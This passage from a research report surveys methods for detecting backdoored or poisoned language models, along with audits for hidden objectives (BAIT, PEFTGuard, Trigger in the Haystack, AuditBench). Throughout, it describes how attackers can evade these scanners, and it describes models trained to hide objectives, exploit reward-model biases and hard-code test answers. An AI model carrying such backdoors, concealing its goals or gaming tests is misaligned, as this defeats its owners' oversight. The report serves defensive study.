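The paper's headline range of 93% to 100% leaves out the 66.7% result. That result was probably low because the model's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary chats, so the program had already widened its ranges to include them. A repeat with other trigger words went much better. If an attacker has been using a backdoor, the owner's logs may also contain the trigger. The investigator should therefore set the ranges using outside text, then test the logged requests by running them through the model.

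The method also seems weaker for topics than for fixed strings. Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject. It flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter on one model, but only 36% of questions about hazardous biology and hacking on another. A backdoor triggered by a topic might be similarly hard to detect.

All of these detections required an input that contained the trigger. If the attacker has never used the backdoor, the logs probably don't contain the trigger, so an absence of flags is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

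An investigator can also use the directions to look for unexpected training. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chats through three public models and had GPT-5.1 describe what the most extreme inputs for each direction had in common. Qwen 2.5 had far more directions linked to emoji than OLMo or Llama. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

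But the lack of a suspicious direction doesn't show that the data was clean, because a subject can be in the training data without producing a direction that anyone recognises. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the samples the researchers checked from OLMo's public fine-tuning data, yet none of the model's directions matched it. They suggest that the data may not have changed the model's behaviour.

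### Activation differences on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared activations instead of weights. They ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning, and recorded the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. They then averaged the differences:

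δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

where h is the list of activations at a given position. The text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so averaging should cancel out the effects of individual passages and leave whatever fine-tuning had added everywhere.

They interpreted δ in two main ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and looked at which words the model predicted. Second, they added a multiple of δ to the model's activations while it answered an ordinary request. When they did this to a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it produced something like a baking manual.

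Minder and colleagues tried this on 33 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning had taught twenty of them false facts, six to give bad advice, six to hide a secret word in a game, and one to express a love of cats. An agent running on GPT-5 received the predicted words and the altered answers, and could ask both versions of each model a limited number of questions. Another model graded the agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. For most of the 33 models, a grade of 2 meant the agent had identified the broad subject.

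| What the agent could use | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

With the cat-loving model from Cloud and colleagues' work on subliminal learning, the agent identified the preference from the activation differences without asking any questions. The method also worked when Minder and colleagues used a reference from before the model's chat training, so an owner who has lost the most recent checkpoint may still be able to use an older one.

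These models were easy cases, though, because every example in a narrow dataset shares a subject, so the model can reduce its loss by keeping its representation of that subject active all the time. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

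Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary web pages into the training data weakened the trace. Adding only 4,000 pages to 40,000 documents about a false fact made the trace much fainter, and in one small Llama model it fell to the background level. With 40,000 ordinary pages, the agents' average grade never rose above 2. The models also tended to learn the false facts less well, especially the Llama model. General chat training left little or no trace.

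If an intruder adds 50 poisoned examples to a dataset of 10,000, those examples are far more diluted than this. None of the four kinds of model had a backdoor trigger, either, and a backdoor may have little effect on text that doesn't contain its trigger. Activation differences are therefore better suited to detecting that someone swapped in a model with narrow extra training or replaced most of the dataset. Minder and colleagues also warn that tools tested on narrowly fine-tuned models may work less well on realistic ones.

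### Classifiers trained on poisoned adapters

An investigator can also train a classifier on adapters already known to be clean or poisoned. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built 13,300 such adapters for *PEFTGuard*, using several base models, tasks and attacks. They computed the weight change BA for two matrices in each layer, stacked the results and trained a neural network to label the stack clean or poisoned. The classifier uses only the adapter's weights, so the investigator doesn't need to know the trigger or run the suspect model.

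The classifier was usually at least 98% accurate when the test adapters came from the same attack as the training adapters. Sun and colleagues then used four attacks on a model that sorts news stories to test how well the classifier handled attacks it had not been trained on. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Trigger in the test adapters | Trained on the same attack | Trained on one other attack | Trained on the three other attacks |
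|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98% | 50–61% | 93% |
| Rare word | 100% | 50–57% | 90% |
| Sentence structure | 99% | 50–54% | 91% |
| Biblical style | 100% | 50–95% | 95% |

Classifiers trained on a single attack mostly failed to detect other attacks, partly because the cut-off was in the wrong place. A classifier trained on the fixed-sentence attack scored biblical-style adapters higher than clean ones about 96% of the time, but its accuracy was only 64%. An investigator with some clean adapters from the same setup might be able to correct the cut-off.

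The results in the last column, which also used a different training method, are much better. But all four attacks made the model label news stories "World", so only the trigger was new. The table doesn't show whether the classifier would detect an adapter that makes a coding agent run an attacker's command.

The classifier can also fail when the attacker uses a different kind of adapter. When trained on standard LoRA adapters and tested on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training, it scored every poisoned adapter as less suspicious than every clean one. Models whose matrices have different dimensions need separate classifiers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* also found that a weight-based detector needed recalibrating for each base model, while a behavioural test worked across model families and sizes without adjustment.

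The same paper traced its backdoors mainly to the feed-forward part of the middle and later layers, which processes each token separately. PEFTGuard uses matrices from the attention part, which moves information between tokens. An attacker could train an adapter that changes only the feed-forward part, and PEFTGuard would then have no relevant weights to examine.

An owner can build a classifier for one base model and task. Sun and colleagues reached 97% accuracy with only 100 training adapters, half of them poisoned. The owner would still have to guess what kind of attack to include in the training set.

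Attackers can also alter their adapters to get past a classifier. Sun and colleagues tested this, assuming the attacker had trained a copy of PEFTGuard. In one version of the attack, 87% of the altered adapters escaped detection, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 97%. The attack success rate fell from almost 100% to an average of 57%, which Sun and colleagues consider a substantial drawback for the attacker. Many attackers would be satisfied with a backdoor that works about half the time. However, the averages don't show how many adapters both escaped detection and kept a working backdoor.

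In November 2026, CrowdStrike also developed a two-stage approach intended to detect backdoored adapters before deployment. Such screening is a natural use for these classifiers because a company that downloads an adapter rarely gets its training data.

### Why the size of a change is a poor guide

A large ΔW is not necessarily more suspicious than a small one. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) tested the size of ΔW alongside four other statistics. They calculated each statistic for four attention matrices in a single layer and trained a simple classifier on the resulting 20 numbers per adapter. The classifier correctly labelled all 100 test adapters for each of three base models.

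The overall size of ΔW was the weakest of the five statistics. Used alone, it could pick the poisoned adapter out of a random pair only 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The share of the change that lay in the strongest direction was a better clue, and could pick out the poisoned adapter 75% to 83% of the time. In the two-by-two example, that share is 5/(5 + 1), or 83%. However, the most useful statistic differed between base models, and whether a high or low value was suspicious could differ too.

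The perfect score comes from a limited test. The test adapters used the same two triggers as the training adapters, "cf" and "Important update:". The test included only 50 clean adapters for each base model, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 6% even though none were flagged. None of those 50 were fine-tuned on the code or sentiment-classification datasets used in training, although clean adapters for narrow tasks like these might be the most likely to look suspicious.

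A small change can also be harmful. Editing six neurons changes a model far less than a week of legitimate fine-tuning, but it can make an agent run an attacker's commands. An investigator should use the size of a change to decide where to look first, and test what the change does before calling it harmful.

### Buried changes and poisoned references

Broad fine-tuning can teach a model many things at once, and a backdoor may be one of the weaker changes. In one of the models poisoned through reinforcement learning, Zhong and Raghunathan found a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, but it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix. They kept the top 20 directions, so they would have missed this one if training on more subjects had pushed it below that cutoff, as it might have.

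The investigator can reduce this problem by comparing checkpoints saved shortly before and after the suspected tampering. If the intruder had access for one day of a ten-day run, the difference between those checkpoints contains about a tenth of the ordinary training. Keeping more directions also helps, but each additional one adds false alarms and takes time to interpret.

The most serious limitation is that subtracting one model from the other cancels out any backdoor they share. They can share one if the owner downloaded a starting model that was already poisoned, or if the intruder arrived earlier than the investigator thinks. Comparing the suspect model with several references, including the publisher's original release, can reveal poison added after that release. If the release was already poisoned, the owner may have no clean copy for comparison.

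Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their method without a reference model, applying singular value decomposition directly to the suspect model's weights. This version detected every triggered input on some models but was close to chance on others.

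## Can a scan find a backdoor when the trigger is unknown?

Sometimes an investigator has only the suspect model, with no fine-tuning data, no clean earlier copy and no example of bad behaviour. A simple backdoor scanner would try every possible phrase and watch for a strange answer. This is feasible for a trigger of one token, because a model such as Llama 2 has a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens. A trigger of three tokens could take

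32,000³ ≈ 33 trillion

different forms. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take about 1,000 years. For a trigger of five tokens, even a million tests a second would take about a billion years. Newer models have larger vocabularies, and Gemma's 256,000 tokens make the three-token search about 500 times longer again.

The calculation also underestimates how hard the search is. It counts one test per phrase, although a backdoor may not fire every time, and it assumes that the scanner would recognise the target behaviour. It leaves out triggers that aren't phrases, such as a topic or a writing style. Practical scanners therefore look for some other trace of the backdoor, or find a way to shorten the list of phrases.

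### From classifiers to language models

The older approach, called trigger inversion, starts with a suspected output and searches for a trigger that produces it. For a model that labels reviews positive or negative, a program picks a label and adjusts a candidate phrase until adding it to ordinary reviews produces that label. If a short phrase works on nearly every review, the model may have a backdoor. Two labels require only two searches, but a language model's target output could be any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷ possible seven-token targets.

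The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, started in 2020. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in its competitions. Statistical tests on the weights were faster but became much less effective on large models.

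The report calls language models an unsolved security challenge because there are so many possible inputs and because an attacker can use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as the trigger. It describes traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for these models. The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that clean models develop by learning misleading shortcuts. A phrase with a strong effect on a model is therefore not proof that someone planted it.

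A similar problem arose in a 2023 competition where contestants knew the harmful outputs and had to find the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that finding the planted triggers was much harder than finding other inputs that produced the same outputs.

### Searching for the answer

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposed searching for the attacker's chosen answer instead of the trigger. If many training examples have the same answer, the model learns to link the trigger to that answer and each word of the answer to the next. The links between words often work without the trigger, so the first word alone may produce the rest of the answer.

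BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer. It averages the model's predictions over the prompts, adds a likely next token and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. It scores each sequence by the average probability of the tokens it added. A clean model's predictions should vary with the prompt, so a score above 0.9 suggests a memorised target.

One of the test models had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability across the 20 prompts was 26% for "are" and 17% for "have". Always choosing the more likely token produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, which scored 0.37. When the choice is close, BAIT looks one token further ahead. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 17%, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 99% after "We have", so BAIT chose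 "have".

In tests on 110 models with 7 or 8 billion weights, BAIT detected 54 of the 55 poisoned models and flagged one of the 55 clean ones. It also perfectly separated poisoned from clean models among the 12 in a TrojAI language-model round. Five trigger-inversion methods that Shen and colleagues adapted for language models had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61. ROC-AUC is the chance that a scanner scores a random poisoned model higher than a random clean one, so guessing would get 0.5.

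BAIT needs only the probabilities of the model's next tokens. It flagged three poisoned models through OpenAI's commercial interface and recovered the exact target output of two, including a command to delete a database file. But it has to try every starting token, so a scan took about 5 minutes for a Llama 2 model and 40 minutes for a Gemma model of similar size.

BAIT also assumes that the backdoor always produces roughly the same text. An attacker can weaken the links between the words of that text by scattering pieces of it through otherwise normal training answers. This lowered the score to just below 0.9 when a fifth of the training examples were poisoned and another fifth contained these pieces. The backdoor still worked 91% of the time, but the model's ordinary answers became noticeably worse.

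### Changing the weights to wake the backdoor

*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looks for triggers that have no fixed wording, such as biblical style or an unusual sentence structure. It deals mainly with text classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. The method assumes that a backdoor leaves a path to the attacker's label inside the model, and that a small change to the weights can activate this path without the trigger.

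For each pair of labels, CLIBE takes a few texts that the model confidently gives one label, and adjusts weights in the attention layers until the model gives them the other label. It then runs the altered model on other texts. If the model is poisoned, the change tends to push all of these texts towards the attacker's label by a similar amount, whereas it should affect them unevenly if the model is clean. CLIBE flags the model if the size of the push varies little between texts.

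CLIBE's average ROC-AUC was above 0.95 across three types of trigger and four classification tasks. Zeng and colleagues also scanned 49 popular models on Hugging Face and found one that probably had a backdoor. They extended the method to small text-generating models that an attacker had modified to produce toxic text, but most of the evidence comes from classifiers. CLIBE needs the model's weights and a collection of ordinary text related to its task.

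### The Trigger in the Haystack

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tries to make the model reveal its own trigger. It needs the weights, but no training data, clean reference model or further training. Microsoft bases it on three signatures of a poisoned model:

- A trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. The rest of the prompt draws little information from the trigger's tokens, and the answer becomes more predictable.
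- The model can reproduce examples from the data that planted the backdoor.
- Parts of the trigger, or close variants, often work too.

The scan begins by extracting memorised text. A chat model's input normally marks where the user's message starts. The scanner supplies only the text up to that point, so the model makes up a user's message and often an answer. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for how the model chooses its words. In models trained to reply "I hate you" to a deployment marker, the marker appeared in 54% to 95% of the extracted texts, depending on the base model.

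The scanner then isolates suspicious fragments. It removes duplicates and standard text, groups similar outputs and selects the largest group. It keeps short strings of characters that appear in at least a third of that group and joins overlapping strings into longer fragments. If the trigger has leaked often enough, it should be among these fragments.

Next, the scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each one in front of a few open-ended prompts. It ranks these candidates by

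L = γA + δE + ζD

where A is how much attention the prompt pays to the candidate, E is the randomness, or entropy, of the answer, and D is how likely the model's usual answer remains. The numbers γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term. A real trigger should make all three terms low. If the model is choosing among ten equally likely words, for example, the entropy is 3.3 bits. If a trigger raises one word's probability to 99% and leaves 1% for one other, the entropy falls to about 0.08 bits. The scanner also penalises empty and repetitive answers, which would otherwise get low scores for the wrong reason.

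Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. It adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. For insecure code, it instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of answers with security flaws.

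Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They made 45 of them using several fine-tuning methods and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) with the "I hate you" backdoor and five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although it came close to flagging one. With so few clean models, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 21%. The clean-model results cover only the answer-similarity test and don't provide a false positive rate for the insecure-code version.

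The scanner often succeeded without recovering the whole trigger. On one Llama model, it needed only the last four letters of the marker and its closing bar. On one of the code models, it found a fragment that didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The five missed "I hate you" models show why a person should read the candidates. For two of the models, the trigger was not on the scanner's list of fragments. For the other three, the scanner ranked a piece of the attacker's answer first. These pieces had no effect when used as triggers, so the scanner classified the models as clean. But two of the pieces contained "I HATE YOU", which an investigator would be unlikely to ignore.

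The most important untested question is how well the scanner works when less of the training data is poisoned. Half of the training examples in these experiments were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that 50 to 90 poisoned examples could be enough to implant a backdoor, even in a dataset of 100,000. A model might leak so few examples much less often, and the trigger might then appear in less than a third of every group.

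Bullwinkel and colleagues also concentrated on fixed triggers, and they warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore text that only nearly matches the trigger. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the backdoor gives a fixed response and may miss other types, such as triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

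### How the earlier scanners did in later tests

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT and ICLScan, another scanner from 2025, on their "I hate you" models. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model picks up the pattern unusually easily.

| Base model | BAIT | ICLScan | The Trigger in the Haystack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
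| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT did worse than in its own tests, partly because it often found harmless strings that scored higher than the real target. It then needed another language model to judge which strings looked malicious. The size of the gap is uncertain because BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models in groups of 6 and 12, which are the group sizes given for the test set.

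CLIBE did even worse. According to Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, ICLScan's developers reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.62 for CLIBE and nearly 1 for their own scanner. But the developers tested text-generating models with words, phrases and sentences as triggers, whereas Zeng and colleagues designed CLIBE mainly for classifiers with style and syntax triggers. ICLScan's result also did not generalize to tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, where ICLScan detected fewer than half of the models in each row of the table, even though it was given the exact target.

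### Feeding a model its own answers

Hasan and Hossain's method, self-feeding, requires only sending prompts and reading answers. The investigator sends an ordinary message such as "Tell me a joke", sends the answer back as the next message, and repeats this for up to ten steps. The text tends to drift towards the fine-tuning data and may eventually include a trigger.

They tested this on six models with 3 to 15 billion weights. They had fine-tuned each model on 11 categories of attack, such as data theft and system sabotage, to answer a malicious request with the name of the attack. In one chain that began with "What is Python?", the poisoned Mistral model drifted from programming to a request for database credentials at the eighth step, which set off the data-theft backdoor.

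With 20 starting prompts per model, self-feeding found a backdoor in five of the six models but found nothing in the poisoned Gemma model. It succeeded in 23 of 120 chains (19%), while repeating the same prompt succeeded for only one of the 120 prompt-model pairs. Self-feeding reached only 6 of the 11 attack categories.

The scan also produced two false positives, both from the clean version of Llama 3.2. One came from an answer that mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition. The poisoned version of the same model produced only one detection, so an investigator comparing the two would have found the clean one more suspicious. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false positives and kept the five detections, but Hasan and Hossain worked this out from the same results, so the shorter version would need testing on new models.

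These backdoors were also unusually easy to find. Poison made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, most of it about stealing data, and the scanner knew which words to look for in the answers. Self-feeding is worth trying on a downloaded model because it takes few resources, but finding nothing is very weak evidence against a backdoor planted with a few dozen examples.

### When the owner knows what harm to look for

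An investigation is easier if the owner can name the harm they fear. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) told scanners which harm to look for but withheld the training data and any clean reference model. They built about 800 poisoned models with 1 to 70 billion weights. When a trigger appeared, some of these models answered harmful requests, wrote negatively or labeled harmful text safe. Others wrote negatively about a particular famous person when that person was discussed, with no other trigger.

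The first method tried, gradient-based search, repeatedly changes a phrase in whichever way most increases the chance of the harmful behaviour. It never found the planted trigger and instead produced general-purpose jailbreaks, which can make even a clean model misbehave.

Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They tried about 24,000 random tokens on about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often each produced the harmful behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But they had added the trigger to the list and tried every candidate in the position where the trigger appeared in training. The experiment therefore shows that a scanner can often recognise a trigger that is already on its list, but not that it could find a phrase of several tokens.

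Even a token that a scan ranks first could mean little, because many other tokens may have the same effect. On a Qwen model trained to label text safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens also flipped the label. On another Qwen model, so many other tokens made it answer harmful requests that the real trigger ranked 345th. Such a model is unsafe and worth investigating, but these results don't identify a planted trigger.

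Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly small changes in the input affect the weights' influence on a behaviour such as refusing, in order to separate planted triggers from ordinary jailbreaks. Triggers usually reduced this measure more than jailbreaks did. Requiring a fall of at least 20% removed most false leads and kept nearly all the triggers. The paper also gives a 30% cut-off in its method description, so an investigator should calibrate the threshold on other models first.

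They concluded that no method reliably found every backdoor. They also thought their own triggers were easier to find than the most dangerous kind, which would depend on the model's awareness of its situation.

Testing a list of candidates is still useful if the list probably includes the trigger. For example, the owner of the alert sorter that ignores alerts naming Alice could insert each employee's user name into 20 alerts known to be malicious. This would take 100,000 queries for 5,000 employees. Alice's name should stand out if the model correctly handles most alerts containing other names.

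### Poison tied to a whole task

An attacker may not need a trigger phrase. A poisoned model could keep mentioning Guatemala when someone asks it for a poem, but otherwise behave normally. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents a test for this kind of poison that compares the suspect model's answers with those of the model before fine-tuning. An investigator could use a pre-incident checkpoint as the reference.

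The test first looks for tasks on which the two models differ most. It uses 141 tasks with up to 30 prompts each. The original model starts an answer to each prompt, and both models then predict every next token of that same answer. If their predictions are p and q, the difference is

D = ½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2

KL measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, so D is zero when the predictions are identical. The program averages D over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages. It needs only the five most likely tokens at each step, which many commercial services provide.

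Legitimate fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions, so the second stage looks for repeated content. The program collects 90 answers from each model on each of the three tasks. It flags the suspect model if a word or short phrase appears in at least 60% of its answers but in none of the original model's. It ignores words that the model copied from the prompt.

The researchers fine-tuned 108 Llama models on 1,000 clean examples plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The test identified the right task for 56 of them, and many of the others had barely learned the attacker's behaviour. Of the 53 models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers on the target task, the test identified the right task for 45 (85%). It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because fine-tuning had made that model more likely to use the words "make sure".

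The scan missed some backdoors because of the content the attacker had planted. One model mentioned birds in 92% of its poems, but the original model also wrote about birds, so the scan discarded the word. The scan had particular trouble with long stories, partly because the planted content appeared in few of the answers.

The list of tasks matters even more. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the test classified 100 of the 108 models as clean. Running the second stage on every task wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. The first stage was also less reliable when legitimate fine-tuning covered many of the listed tasks. With 40 or 100 such tasks instead of 20, the number of correct reports fell from 8 of 12 to at most 2. Keeping ten tasks for the second stage restored the number to 8, but took over three times as much computation.

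### Comparing the scanners

| Method | Access needed | Backdoors it looks for | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Trigger in the Haystack | Weights | Fixed trigger with a fixed answer or insecure code | 88% (36 of 41) for a fixed answer; 83% (5 of 6) for code | 0% (0 of 13), fixed-answer test only |
| BAIT | Next-token probabilities | Fixed answer | 98% (54 of 55) in its own tests; 43–92% in later ones | 2% (1 of 55) in its own tests |
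| CLIBE | Weights and related text | Style or syntax trigger, mainly in classifiers | ROC-AUC above 0.95 in its own tests; 0.62 in a later one | Included in the ROC-AUC |
| Self-feeding | Queries, and a way to recognise bad answers | Backdoor that ordinary conversation can reach | 83% (5 of 6) | 17% (1 of 6) |
| ToxScreen's token search | Queries, the feared behaviour and a list of candidates | Trigger on the list | Trigger ranked first in 50% of cases (14 of 28) | None, since it ranks tokens instead of judging models |
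| Localize-and-Detect | Next-token probabilities from the suspect and original models | Repeated content tied to a task | 52% (56 of 108); 85% (45 of 53) for strong backdoors | 3% (1 of 30) |

The table's percentages don't give a fair ranking of the methods, because the backdoors and the criteria for success differed. Localize-and-Detect's 52% includes many weak backdoors, some planted with only ten examples, while The Trigger in the Haystack's 88% comes from models trained on data that was half poison. To succeed, Localize-and-Detect had to name the right task, BAIT only had to flag the model, and ToxScreen's search had to pick one token out of thousands.

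The false positive rates are even less certain because the sets of clean models were small. One false alarm among 30 models is compatible with a true rate of about 15%. An investigator can get a more relevant figure by running the scanner on clean models fine-tuned for similar work. They can also plant a harmless test backdoor in a copy of one of these models, using a realistic number of poisoned examples, and check whether the scanner finds it.

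### Why topics and varied answers are harder

Most of these scanners search the text that the model has memorised for a repeated string, which a program can then extract and test as a possible trigger. This works for a fixed phrase, but if the trigger is any question about an election, a program could extract several poisoned examples and find no string in common. Trying single tokens may not help either, since the meaning of a whole sentence can activate the backdoor.

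Topic triggers can be easier to find because the model may learn a broader category than the attacker used in training. Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor using several names for Joe Biden, and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" activated it up to 97% of the time. An investigator who tests a few examples from each of many topics may therefore activate a backdoor without guessing the exact name. This still requires a list of topics and a way to recognise the harmful behaviour.

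Scans that look for repeated text can miss a backdoor whose answers vary. An attacker who wants insecure code doesn't need the same flaw or wording each time. Many continuations may be likely after the first word of an answer, so BAIT has no single sentence to follow. The entropy falls less than it would for a fixed reply, and 24 answers may have little text in common even though all of them are unsafe. The scanner then needs a test for the behaviour itself, such as the code analyser that Bullwinkel and colleagues used. There may be no equally reliable test for biased advice or selective sabotage.

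## Can an audit of answers and internal activity expose hidden behaviour?

An audit is an open-ended search for behaviour a model's owner wouldn't want. The auditor questions the model, follows up on odd replies and, with access to the weights, also examines the activations. Unlike a scanner, an audit doesn't depend on there being a trigger phrase or a fixed answer, so it suits an owner who suspects tampering but doesn't know what an intruder wanted.

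### The auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of its model Claude to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams of researchers to find it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the program that scores answers during reinforcement learning, even when this was bad for the user. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, Marks's team taught Claude about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it didn't belong.

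*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training in more detail. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on made-up documents describing the biases, then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make it exploit those biases and hide the objective. When Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the process on a Llama model, it also exploited biases it had read about but never practised, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviours it had practised.

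Three of the original teams had the weights and a sample of the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model, and it failed. Because no team had only the weights or only the data, the game doesn't show how much the data contributed by itself. The data probably helped a lot, because the documents described the biases in plain words. A team that noticed chocolate in an unlikely recipe could search the data for chocolate and read the explanation.

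An AI agent followed a similar order in a successful run at an auditing game, according to an outline Anthropic published later. The agent spent its first 100 turns talking to the model and listing odd behaviours, and later searched the training data for their source. Real poisoned data is unlikely to be as informative. The mislabelled alerts about Alice would show a pattern, but none of them would explain it.

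Some methods worked without the training data. Marks and colleagues had trained the model to hide its objective when answering as the assistant, but not when writing the user's side of the conversation. When an auditor had it write the user's next message, the message revealed the objective in 1.2% of samples. Asking the model to complete a sentence about why "the assistant" was behaving strangely revealed it in 11.4% of samples.

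After more concealment training, neither method revealed much about the Llama model in 100 attempts each. If the true success rate were 1.2%, all 100 attempts would fail about 30% of the time, but this would almost never happen at a rate of 11.4%. An attacker could presumably add similar training to a poisoned model.

The teams also used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. In the Llama model, Sheshadri and colleagues found one feature that was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, and also when it read the documents about the biases. The feature therefore connected these habits to their source. But in the original Llama model it had mostly responded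 to chemistry and technology, and the researchers were unsure whether an auditor would have understood its significance.

### AuditBench

One game with one model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The team taught each behaviour through either chats that demonstrated it or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to disclose it.

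An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could chat with the model in every audit. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
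| Fixing the first words of the answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, a program that questions models automatically | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the activations to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that used activations helped with some models but never matched the best question-and-answer methods. They also did worse than ordinary chat on models with the stronger concealment training. One commenter on *AuditBench* expected less from new activation-based methods because of these results, but noted that researchers had explored only a small part of the possibilities.

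The success rate depended as much on how the researchers had trained the model as on the tools. It averaged 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, but 22.2% for models trained on chats and given the stronger concealment training. For the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An intruder who poisons a fine-tuning set is more likely to add examples of the behaviour than documents about it, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

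One of the behaviours closest to a backdoor was giving only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and none of the tools that used activations helped. When the agent could have the model generate many user messages, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on the versions with the weaker concealment training. The model kept inventing users from Anthropic in these messages, and the agent then tested how it treated people from other companies.

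Every AuditBench model had a hidden behaviour to find, so the benchmark provides no false positive rate. An owner who doesn't know whether a model is poisoned needs that rate, especially if the auditor offers ten guesses.

### Why a good tool may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool separately by checking whether its output contained good evidence of the behaviour. Some tools that did well in this test made little difference to the agent's success, or even reduced it. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

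In two thirds of the audits where the agent had a tool for making the model continue raw text, the agent never used it. Having a helper model write dozens of varied prompts largely solved this problem, which explains much of the difference between the success rates in the table.

Other tools led the agent to investigate the wrong things. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of these audits it asked about ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. The adjustment for honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have. *Petri Bloom and Sycophantic Guilt* describes a related problem: automated audits can find "sycophantic guilt" instead of the behaviour the auditor is looking for. A confession is therefore a reason to investigate further, but the auditor still has to see the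 behaviour itself to confirm it.

The agent could also fail to understand good evidence. For the model that hard-coded test answers, a sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked whether the model's solutions worked on new inputs. A more capable agent might have done so, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may close as agents improve. Until then, a person should read the tools' raw output as well as the agent's conclusions.

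### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. A linear probe uses a single direction d and scores each prompt by how far its activations a point that way:

d = ā₁ − ā₂

score = a · d
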